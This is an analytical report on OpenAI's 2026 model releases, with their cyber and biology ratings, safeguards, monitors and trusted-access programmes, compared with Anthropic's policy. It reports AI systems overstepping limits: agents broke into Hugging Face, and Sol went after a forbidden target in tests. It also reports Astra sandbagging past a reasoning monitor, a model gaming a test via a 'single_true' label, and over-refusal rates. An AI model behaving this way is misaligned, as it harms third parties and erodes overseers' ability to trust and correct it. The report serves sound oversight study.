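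OpenAI used the preview to keep working on the safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration. Axios did not describe the changes. The monitors' recall was almost the same in June and July, so the changes may have fixed particular weaknesses without improving detection overall.

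### The executive order

Two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director, made the request. Axios described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

The administration was then setting up a testing system under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump had signed on 2 June. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The agencies also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, in consultation with other officials, according to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework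 for Frontier Models* (2026). A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, Tom's Hardware reported.

The 60 days ran until 1 August. In June there was no finished process for GPT-5.6 to go through, and OpenAI and the government worked one out as they went along.

Whether a model counts as a covered frontier model under the order depends on a classified test, not on OpenAI's High rating. The test concerns only cybersecurity and has its own threshold, so the biology rating was irrelevant. A source told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, a comparison with Anthropic's most capable models. Officials made the request because of the model's cybersecurity capability, which was also the basis for one of its two High ratings, and not because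 of the rating itself.

How free OpenAI was to refuse is open to dispute. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* quotes a clause stating that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. But in July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" after tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A White House official objected to the term, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions belong to the companies.

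Altman's memo, however, said the government was approving access one customer at a time, according to Quartz (2026). Earlier in June, the Commerce Department had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw them. OpenAI described its own situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, Fortune (2026) reported. It probably was legally voluntary, but refusing must have looked risky after what had just happened to Anthropic.

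### The preview and OpenAI's objection to it

About 20 organisations joined the preview. They could use the models only through the API and Codex, including via Amazon's Bedrock platform. OpenAI did not disclose the organisations' names or types, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. In *GPT 5.6 release*, the blogger ndurner listed Ethan Mollick, Derya Unutmaz and Peter Gostev as individuals with access.

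Some people may have had the models much earlier. On release day, Axios quoted Pietro Schirano, chief executive of MagicPath AI, who wrote that he had been testing GPT-5.6 "for months". If he meant that literally, he had some version of it before the red-teamers started on 3 June. Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot platform T3 Chat, wrote that he had lost access but did not say why.

OpenAI argued that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the preview as a short-term step towards wider release while helping the administration develop a process that would work for later models.

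The point about defenders matters because Sol found real flaws in widely used software in tests, and defenders without access can't use it to find and fix such flaws before attackers do. A 13-day delay does them fairly little harm, though, and it gave OpenAI time to close jailbreaks that attackers could otherwise have used from the first day. The objection would be stronger if every major release had to wait 30 days, or if officials kept choosing the first customers without published criteria. Early access is commercially valuable, and the order gives the government a say in who gets it, as Tom's Hardware noted.

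OpenAI had less reason to hold back Terra and Luna than Sol. It described Terra's performance as competitive with GPT-5.5, which had been public for two months. Luna was worse than GPT-5.5 at turning known browser flaws into exploits. The preview covered the whole family, so OpenAI also kept these two models from the public for 13 days, which did little to limit what attackers could get.

### GPT-5.5 had the same rating and no such preview

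OpenAI had also rated GPT-5.5 High in cybersecurity and biology. Codersera's *OpenAI May 2026* (2026) dates its launch to 23 April, with same-day access through the API, paid ChatGPT plans and Codex. OpenAI still tested the safeguards before the launch, and Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research there, confirmed that third parties had tested them for cyber and biological risks, according to a CNBC report summarised in AnIntent's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5 With Agentic Computing Focus*.

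A High rating therefore does not by itself lead to a limited preview. Sol was much better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits, which helps explain why the government was more worried in June. The executive order also did not yet exist in April. OpenAI has sometimes restricted a High model on its own initiative, as in February, when it held back full API access to GPT-5.3-Codex.

### What ordinary users got in July

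From 9 July, access depended mainly on the product and the user's plan. The table leaves out the API, where developers could use all three models. Go is a low-priced subscription, and ChatGPT Work is an agent that produces documents and other work from a user's apps and files.

| Product | Free and Go users | Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT conversations | GPT-5.5 Instant, until August | Sol, at medium effort or higher |
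| ChatGPT Work and Codex | Terra | Sol, Terra or Luna |

Free users could thus use a GPT-5.6 model with two High ratings from the first day, as long as they used Work or Codex.

In cybersecurity, what users outside the trusted access programme can do depends largely on how much of the work a person directs. They can look for vulnerabilities themselves with a model's help, or have it automate a company's routine security operations. The monitors block large-scale vulnerability searches that a model runs on its own.

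In biology, the monitors block some help that would make risky laboratory work easier. OpenAI's examples include improving a method for growing or modifying a toxin, and scaling up a restricted process. A researcher may have a good reason to ask for either.

These limits also make the published cyber scores a poor guide to what ordinary customers will get. OpenAI ran those tests with reduced safeguards, according to a footnote in the launch announcement. Someone who chooses Sol for its ExploitBench score may find that the monitors block the same kind of work.

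### Trusted access for security work

Trusted Access for Cyber is part of a wider OpenAI programme called Daybreak. Individuals verify their identity and request access, and organisations can apply on behalf of their teams. Members get more precise safeguards for verified work in environments they have permission to test. OpenAI lists four main uses:

- checking whether reported vulnerabilities are real and deciding which to fix first
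- analysing malware
- building systems that detect attacks
- confirming that a patch works

Defenders need looser limits for tasks such as testing a patch. The most convincing test is often to run the attack the patch should stop, which requires a working exploit. A monitor that sees only the request for the exploit cannot easily distinguish a patch test from preparation for a crime.

Individual members had until 1 September to turn on Advanced Account Security with a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential held on a physical device. Those who did not would go back to default access. The requirement is presumably meant to stop criminals from taking over verified accounts and getting their looser limits. OpenAI also said it was taking steps to restrict access for high-risk organisations and in high-risk jurisdictions, but did not name them.

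Verifying someone's identity doesn't show what they intend to do, so OpenAI still monitors verified members. Verification does make misuse riskier for them, because OpenAI knows who it has banned and could help investigators find them. OpenAI may also invite a flagged user to apply for trusted access, which makes sense for a defender whose legitimate work keeps setting off the monitors.

OpenAI also had a specialised security model in this generation, GPT-5.6 Cyber, which CNA later reported was rated High. OpenAI did not list it in the general release on 9 July, when it directed security professionals to Trusted Access for Cyber. GPT-5.6 Cyber had the same cybersecurity rating as Luna, so the rating does not show how freely a model is available.

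### Trusted access for biology

Trusted Access for Biology Research is open only to organisations. OpenAI developed it from an earlier scheme called Life Science Special Access. OpenAI checks each institution, reviews how it intends to use the models, and monitors that use. Members use the mainline models but can get some dual-use answers that the monitors would block for others, for example on developing treatments or preparing for outbreaks.

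There are reasons to be stricter in biology than in cybersecurity. A company can often patch its software after an attack, but nobody can recall a pathogen that has begun to spread. An institution can also supervise its researchers and has a reputation to protect. But a biologist who works alone, or at a university that has not joined, cannot apply individually for the looser limits, as an independent cybersecurity researcher can.

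OpenAI described the purpose and general conditions of both programmes in the July card, but did not say how many applicants it accepts or how long approval takes. Those details matter a lot to someone whose work the monitors have just blocked. A defender responding to an attack needs an answer within hours, so approval that takes weeks would be of little use.

### Retrying a blocked prompt

ChatGPT and Codex let users easily retry a prompt on "lower-capability models" when Sol's safeguards interfere. OpenAI has not named the models. They could be Terra and Luna, older models, or both.

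The choice matters because Terra and Luna are also rated High in cybersecurity. Sending a blocked request to Luna would move it from one High model to another, though Luna is much less able to turn a flaw into an attack. Judged by rating alone, an older model below High would be safer. If the retry feature uses Luna, OpenAI must be relying on differences in capability that the shared rating does not show.

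OpenAI's monitors for GPT-5.3-Codex had automatically rerouted suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2. With GPT-5.6, the user can decide whether a weaker model's answer is good enough. Rerouting is less disruptive, especially in a long coding task, but a user who doesn't notice the switch may blame the stronger model for poor work. Retrying makes it clearer what happened but adds a step for the user.

Both methods are based on the assumption that it is acceptable for a weaker model to help with a suspicious request. This will often be true, because most blocked users probably need help with a fairly ordinary task, and an attacker gets less from a weaker model than from Sol. It is less true for the indiscriminate attacks on weakly defended targets that OpenAI worries about, which may not require Sol's full ability.

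### How much legitimate work the safeguards block

OpenAI warned preview users that the safeguards might sometimes interfere with legitimate work and delay some answers. It said the preview was partly meant to test whether people could still do normal work reliably. It has not published a figure for how often they couldn't.

The best available measurements are for biology. GPT-5.4 refused nearly one in three of OpenAI's harmless biology prompts, while Sol refused only about one in 90. But the monitors can still block an answer when the model doesn't refuse, and OpenAI published no false-positive rate for the monitors.

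OpenAI left Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 out of its results on the genomics test GeneBench Pro because Fable refused most of the questions. This account comes from a competitor, but it suggests that a stricter model could refuse far more of a biologist's ordinary work than Sol would.

In cybersecurity, the only figure is the tenfold increase in blocked activity that OpenAI reported for Sol. The size of the increase suggests that most of the newly blocked activity was previously allowed. If the old safeguards caught half of what OpenAI then considered harmful, catching all of it would only double the number of blocks. With a tenfold increase on similar traffic, at least eight in ten blocks would be for activity outside the old definition of harmful. If the old safeguards caught more than half, that share would be higher.

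Some of that activity may well be dangerous, especially with a more capable model. Sol may also attract more people who want to do risky security work, which would increase the number of blocks even if the rules stayed the same. Still, a tenfold increase very likely affects a fair number of defenders.

Early users' comments help little in judging this. The testers whom Axios quoted at release mostly compared Sol's quality with Fable's, and none complained about blocked prompts. But they were software executives and an investor, who would have been less likely to run into the safeguards than a malware analyst or a virologist.

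OpenAI acknowledged the friction and called its approach deliberately conservative. It plans to reduce unnecessary blocks as it learns from real use. In the meantime, it offers retries and trusted access. It is also working with businesses on safety controls that customers can run themselves. Account enforcement is harder to relax, and OpenAI called it a "coarse tool" that may flag valuable defensive work.

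OpenAI also argued that blocking too much creates a security risk, because it slows defenders while attackers can turn to other models, including open-source ones that OpenAI cannot monitor. The argument is stronger when attackers can get similar help elsewhere, since a block on Sol then mostly hurts defenders. When Sol is clearly better at a task, a block deprives attackers of that advantage, and verified defenders can still use it through trusted access. Blocking most hurts people who do legitimate work but have no verified status, such as students, volunteers who maintain open-source software, and researchers in countries that OpenAI considers high-risk.

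### The August update

On 6 August, OpenAI announced that Luna would become the default model for Free and Go users that week. In *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI also promised them a "Think" button that gives Luna more time for hard questions, and unlimited text chats from the following week. Plus and Pro users got an updated Sol with a slider for reasoning effort. OpenAI did not mention a limited preview for either model.

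OpenAI gave the August version of Luna the same High ratings and safeguards as the July version, so the free default still lacked the activation classifiers. The new version answered safely on 93.7% of the severe-risk biology prompts, close to the July version's 94.6%, while the new Sol did so on 95.4%. OpenAI did not repeat the test on harmless biology prompts in the August card, so the update's effect on unnecessary refusals is unknown.

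Free users already had a model rated High in ordinary conversations. The new models replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, which had been ChatGPT's default since May and which OpenAI had also rated High in both categories.

The end of the limit on text chats may matter more for misuse. OpenAI assumes in its threat models that an attacker needs many turns, and a message cap slows the attacker down even if the monitors miss every request. OpenAI said it kept "abuse guardrails" on the unlimited chats but gave no details. Free users also have less to lose from a ban than paying users, who lose a subscription, so the protection depends more on how well OpenAI can recognise banned people when they open new accounts.

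## The Critical rating and the GPT-6 models, August to December 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were being tested on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model turns known software flaws into working attacks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes the break-in to an unreleased model. OpenAI has said that Astra, the flagship it was developing at the time, was not involved. Its posts about Astra don't name the model responsible or give that model's rating.

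A High rating might not have prevented the attack. Under version 2 of the framework, a High rating in cybersecurity requires safeguards for external deployment and for large-scale use by OpenAI's staff. A benchmark run in a research cluster is arguably neither, and OpenAI runs such tests with the usual safeguards reduced.

OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest training runs, which it considered riskiest, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards it used for customers, which it had not applied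 to this test, would have prevented the attack.

### From the first warning to release

After only a few days of internal evaluations, OpenAI concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It published this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and tests.

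This was separate from the two-week pause that OpenAI announced on 18 August. That pause followed the Hugging Face incident and covered reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on the latest models OpenAI intended to release. On the same day, OpenAI said that many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety and alignment work going first. It held back a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August.

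On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, making it the first model to receive that rating. Two days later, 27 days after the first public warning, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the release describes it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. So a Critical rating, like a High one, does not forbid a public release.

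### The evidence that Astra is Critical

OpenAI had ruled out a Critical rating for GPT-5.6 Sol mainly because Sol never completed a working exploit in VulnLMP, the test that involves a long search for flaws in real software. OpenAI retired VulnLMP before rating Astra. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the expert-led tests and new benchmarks that the company relied on instead.

In the expert-led tests, OpenAI asked Astra to compromise a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer. Astra received the source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents. The experts monitored the tests for safety and checked the results, but they could not offer ideas or steer the research.

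Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, using previously unknown flaws. Opening an HTML file was enough for the attack to escape the browser's sandbox and run commands on the computer. The experts then found that the build Astra had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra took less than 12 hours to build a kernel exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

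The benchmark results are strong but harder to interpret. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspects that memory helped. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it used a different one that it remembered from a later year. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra's success rate on these was 31.5%. The two figures may not be directly comparable, because ExploitBench combines the results of five attempts at each flaw. But the newer test is better evidence of what Astra can do with unfamiliar software. Astra also found and used two zero-days in the process.

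Irregular also found a large improvement. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on FrontierCyber, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. One of Astra's attacks let someone without a login read and change any data in a widely used cloud database system. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

That finding raises a doubt about the rating, because the threshold requires working exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's experts demonstrated full attacks on two products, and they intervened once to point Astra to the official browser release. A strict reader could say that OpenAI had shown a few Critical results but not "many".

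The rating still seems right. Without help, Astra did most of what Sol had failed to do with supervision, and it took no more than two days on software that large companies spend heavily to protect. The browser test also comes close to meeting the threshold's other criterion, which is carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target given a broad goal. Wrongly denying the rating would have been a worse mistake than wrongly applying it, as with the rule-outs for GPT-5.6.

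### Whether OpenAI followed its rule on halting development

Version 2 requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, "irrespective of deployment plans", as OpenAI put it, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them. OpenAI had not written the Critical standard in 2025. Between 7 August and 3 September, it described these measures:

- **Isolation.** Code that a model writes must run in stronger sandboxes. One successful break-in should not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network.
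- **Protection of the weights.** OpenAI encrypts saved copies of Astra and limits access to them.
- **Monitoring.** Activation classifiers check every token, the small unit of text in which a model writes. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which also examine the model's reasoning and actions.
- **Alignment tests.** A new version must pass these before staff can use it, and its use is restricted for an initial period.

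OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. In the most serious cases, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An hour might therefore pass before anyone intervenes. That is probably soon enough to interrupt a 12-hour search for new flaws, but it may be too late to stop a model that already has a working exploit.

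OpenAI probably complied with the wording of the halt rule. If the rule took effect with the formal rating on 1 September, OpenAI had already described the main controls and had nothing left to halt. If it took effect on 7 August, OpenAI listed controls that day and stopped the work that did not meet them. It was still implementing the controls eleven days later, but the rule requires it only to specify them.

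The purpose of the rule is harder to satisfy. A standard written in advance would have let outsiders compare Astra's protections with what OpenAI had promised. OpenAI instead published a list of measures that it wrote while already working on the model, and the list did not state what level of performance would be enough. The framework update OpenAI had expected to come first had not appeared either, so OpenAI rated Astra under version 2's definitions.

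### Safeguards and access for Astra

Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI had generated many of these prompts to defeat earlier models, so the gap exaggerates the difference in ordinary use. Half of the prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned the attacks. Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and it added protections against them.

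OpenAI also monitors released copies of Astra for signs that the model is acting outside its user's instructions. If the monitor flags an action, a user in ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review it and continue, but a task in the API stops. The monitor runs alongside the agent and can pause it only after it has started acting, so harm can occur before the pause. OpenAI cannot automatically pause API requests that have no lasting record linking them together.

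OpenAI tested whether Astra would repeat the Hugging Face attack by giving models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planting a tempting but forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after the target in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test after the incident, and in a separate simulation of coding work, Astra's written reasoning showed signs of recognising a test more often than Sol's did.

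When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI wrote that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably if Astra tried it. There is no evidence that Astra deliberately underperformed in its capability tests, but the possibility weakens the findings that it is below Critical in biology and below High in self-improvement, because those findings rest on low scores.

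The limits on ordinary users' access concern cybersecurity. OpenAI planned to allow advanced cyber work for a small group of testers first, then for more defenders through Daybreak. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that Daybreak now had two levels. Daybreak Blue gave defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber blocks, and Daybreak Red gave them GPT-5.6 Cyber for testing exploits and more advanced research.

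According to the Astra card, Astra with the default safeguards completed 2.4% of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. For authorised attacks on a defender's own systems, the completion rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Most people who use Astra therefore get little of the capability that made it Critical, unless they find a jailbreak. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

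### The smaller GPT-6 models stay at High

On 22 September, OpenAI added two cheaper models, Sol and Luna, to the GPT-6 family. Sol was the flagship of GPT-5.6, but GPT-6 Sol is the lower-cost alternative to Astra. Luna is still the fastest and cheapest model. The models in the family no longer all have the same cybersecurity rating.

| Model | Date | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | Self-improvement |
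|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Sol | 22 September | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | High | High | Below High |

The cyber results help explain the split. GPT-6 Sol rarely produced a working exploit for recent flaws, and Luna never did. Sandbox Bench is a new set of 22 challenges based on the kinds of software OpenAI uses to contain its models.

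| Test | Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100% | 81.7% | 43.4% |
| Recent V8 flaws | 31.5% | 5.5% | 0% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 85.4% | 66.3% | 34.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

GPT-6 Sol was not a clear improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had also rated below Critical. The older model scored higher on SEC-Bench Pro (79.1%) and ExploitGym when given enough reasoning effort. OpenAI did not report any expert-led attacks by GPT-6 Sol on a browser or a kernel, so its evidence for ruling out a Critical rating is less thorough than its evidence for rating Astra Critical. The large gap on recent flaws still makes a rating below Critical plausible for GPT-6 Sol.

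The reason for Luna's High rating in cybersecurity is less clear. OpenAI retired both tests that had a High threshold, capture-the-flag and CVE-Bench, because models had saturated them. The flagships may have done so, but the August version of GPT-5.6 Luna had fallen short on CVE-Bench only weeks earlier. Without those tests, OpenAI compared the new models with their predecessors and gave them the same ratings. This is a convenient way to stay cautious, but it cannot show whether a small model has dropped back below the threshold.

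The biology ratings depend on precedent too. OpenAI rated Astra High because it passed three of four tests of laboratory knowledge. One of those passes, on tacit knowledge, depended on counting refusals as correct, which raised Astra's score from 63.3% to 90%. In the published scores, GPT-6 Sol and Luna each passed only two of the four tests. Sol missed the tacit-knowledge threshold by less than a point, and OpenAI does not say whether its score counts refusals as correct. If a High rating required passing a majority of the tests, neither model clearly qualified. OpenAI rated both High anyway, which is the safer choice.

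OpenAI also replaced most of its biology tests for Critical capability. In the retired protein-binding test, exactly one of the five proteins worked. OpenAI had tried to hide this, but some early versions of a model inferred it from a label in the test software containing "single_true". The new tests use unpublished laboratory data and require a model to predict how mutations affect a human protein, which animals' cells three bat coronaviruses can enter, and how a virus that infects bacteria will evolve.

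No GPT-6 model reached any of the Critical thresholds. On the coronavirus test, which had a threshold of 0.75, GPT-6 Sol scored 0.463 and Astra scored 0.45. Sol also scored higher than Astra on the virus-shell test that OpenAI kept from July. The differences are tiny, but this is another case of a cheaper model scoring higher than the flagship.

OpenAI did not test Luna for Critical capability in biology because it scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all four High tests. This rule is explicit and stricter than the one OpenAI gave in July. The rule still depends on the assumption that a model's answers to questions about laboratory problems are some evidence of its ability to design a pathogen.

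GPT-6 Sol and Luna received the safeguards that OpenAI had built for GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna. That would leave GPT-6 Luna, like GPT-5.6 Luna, without activation classifiers, even though it is the easiest of the three models to jailbreak in biology. It refused 73.0% of OpenAI's most severe biological jailbreaks, while GPT-6 Sol refused 81.3% and Astra refused 98.2%.

### GPT-6 Cyber and Daybreak Red

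Daybreak Red is for work that even vetted defenders do not normally need, such as penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its systems. It gives access to models OpenAI trains specially for security. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, GPT-5.6 Cyber is a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with further training in finding zero-days and combining exploits. It also refuses fewer risky requests.

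Its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on 5 November with a Critical rating in cybersecurity. According to CNA, OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. The model also helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI did not say how much of this work people directed, so the totals are better evidence of how many flaws the model can help find and exploit than of how much it can do on its own.

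These numbers also explain why OpenAI limited the release, since a criminal with such an exploit can attack every unpatched machine. OpenAI started with selected Daybreak Red customers and planned to include all approved ones within weeks. On the same day, it opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to everyone in Daybreak Red.

GPT-6 Cyber and Astra have the same cybersecurity rating but very different customers. OpenAI could release Astra widely because refusals and monitors keep most of its offensive ability from users. GPT-6 Cyber is meant to provide that ability, so OpenAI has to rely much more on choosing which customers to trust.

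### The framework rewrite and the new safety reviews

OpenAI said on 18 August that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment, and to account for the environments in which models work. It wanted outside organisations to take part but gave no date, and its November rating of GPT-6 Cyber still used the old labels. Constantin described the plan as a rewrite of rules that mostly date from December 2023. That overlooks the April 2025 changes, but they left the main weakness in place because most of the requirements at High still began with deployment.

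OpenAI made some of the changes before issuing a new document. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and all tests that involve tools for any model at least as capable as Sol, whether or not it plans to release the model. Astra models must also pass alignment tests before internal use, and these tests are separate from the misuse ratings. A model could be well within its thresholds for helping criminals or novices and still fail the alignment tests by exceeding the limits its operators set.

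By November, OpenAI also required the two safety reviews mentioned earlier, one before internal use and one before release. Neither would necessarily have stopped the Hugging Face attack, which happened while OpenAI was still testing the model. Preventing a repeat depends more on the new sandboxes and on monitoring the tests.

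## How Anthropic and Google rate the tiers of their model families

OpenAI's two main rivals also sell their models in several sizes. Anthropic's Claude comes in a small, fast version called Haiku, a mid-sized one called Sonnet, and a larger one called Opus. Google's Gemini has a Pro model and a faster, cheaper one called Flash. Both companies publish rules for dangerous capabilities, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each treat small models differently.

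### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels in 2025

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and later described it as a set of "if-then" commitments. If a model exceeded a certain capability level, such as biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. Each set of safeguards belonged to an AI Safety Level (ASL).

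An ASL describes the safeguards around a model, while OpenAI's High rating describes what the model can do. In 2025 Anthropic chose between ASL-2, its ordinary standard, and the stricter ASL-3. That year's edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* limited ASL-2 to models whose capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A model that had passed a threshold needed ASL-3 safeguards and a further assessment to confirm that it did not need stronger ones.

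The rule is cautious, since a model can be too close to a threshold to qualify for ASL-2 even if no one has proved that it crossed. Anthropic applied the rule this way to Claude Opus 4, which it tested with trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, expert red-teaming, virology tasks and attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for the model, the company could not rule out the level of uplift that called for ASL-3, so it released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. OpenAI used much the same reasoning for ChatGPT agent in the summer of 2025.

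In October 2025, Anthropic released its smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, under ASL-2, a lower safety level than the ASL-3 it applied to Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, according to the announcement reproduced by CMSWire. Anthropic said its tests showed that Haiku posed "only limited risks" of helping to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5 includes an assessment of these risks, so the company did not assume the model was safe because it was small.

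### The 2026 policy and the CB thresholds

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which it calls a "comprehensive rewrite" in its history of the policy's versions (Anthropic, 2026). The company now publishes Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all its deployed models together.

The new policy still has capability thresholds, but the measures tied to them are now plans, which commit Anthropic to less than the earlier "if-then" rule did. A table in an April 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists the thresholds that would call for stronger protection, next to the measures Anthropic plans to take and those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic added in April that it remains free to pause development even where the policy does not require it.

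Two of the thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons:

- **CB-1** covers known weapons. The notes *CB Threat Models* give the definition as significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, in making or obtaining and then using a weapon that could do catastrophic damage.
- **CB-2** covers novel weapons. Developing one takes rare expertise and judgement, so Anthropic looks at whether a model could substitute for the few people who have them. It revised this threshold in May 2026 to match the danger more closely.

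Anthropic treats CB-1 as a precautionary rating, and has acknowledged that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes the threshold. It gives the rating to new models that are about as capable as, or more capable than, older ones it had "conservatively" treated as passing. OpenAI also came to base its ratings on earlier ones, as with GPT-5.5 Instant.

### Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5

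Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in September 2026 and Haiku 5.5 in October. It treats all three as CB-1 and none as CB-2, according to summaries on its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic therefore has very nearly a family-wide rating in this area, a year after it put Haiku 4.5 under the lower standard.

This suggests that small models are catching up, but the comparison isn't exact because the 2025 tests also covered radiological and nuclear weapons and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Haiku also became cheaper over the same year. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model* reports Anthropic's estimate that Haiku 5.5 costs about 75% less to run than Haiku 4.5.

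Anthropic tested some of the three models more thoroughly than others. Expert red-teamers examined Opus 5.5 and found that it had trouble producing original ideas. It sometimes misrepresented scientific papers because it relied on their abstracts, and it made errors that a user without expertise in the field would miss. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace scarce experts and was below CB-2.

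Sonnet 5.5 scored close to Opus 5.5 on three automated tests related to CB-1. Anthropic inferred that Sonnet 5.5 was below CB-2 because Opus 5.5 is below CB-2 and Sonnet 5.5 is less capable on most tests. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5, an earlier mid-sized model, had noted that the model did not advance the frontier set by the larger Opus and Mythos models.

For Haiku 5.5, Anthropic used only automated tests, with no human experts or participants, because the model is not at the frontier. On four tests related to CB-1, Haiku did about as well as Sonnet 5 or better, but worse than Opus 5, the model before Opus 5.5. Anthropic estimated that Haiku's ability to help with novel weapons also lay between those two models, and ruled out CB-2 because stronger models had not reached it.

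This is the same kind of inference that OpenAI made from Sol to Terra and Luna, and it has the same weakness. Haiku 5.5 did better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's most capable models, on part of a test that involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Anthropic reported this exception but said it didn't change the conclusion, because Haiku struggled to design new sequences from its predictions and did poorly on long, open-ended research. These results are better evidence than a general claim that the small model is weaker, because they concern the work a weapons developer would need to do.

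A general measure of capability is a poor substitute for such tests. On Anthropic's index, which combines the results of many tests, Sonnet 5.5 scores 167.93 and Opus 5.5 scores 169.12, but Anthropic considers Sonnet "well below" Opus in its ability to help develop new weapons.

Models with the same rating can have different safeguards. Opus 5.5 has broader biology safeguards that also restrict dual-use research, while Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have the narrower set that Anthropic used for Opus 5. Anthropic thus treats a CB-1 model more strictly as it gets closer to CB-2. OpenAI gave less explanation for Luna's smaller set of safeguards.

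### Cybersecurity at Anthropic

Anthropic's findings under its policy cover alignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons, but include no cybersecurity threshold. Haiku 5.5 therefore has no rating equivalent to Luna's High in cybersecurity, however good it is at finding or exploiting flaws.

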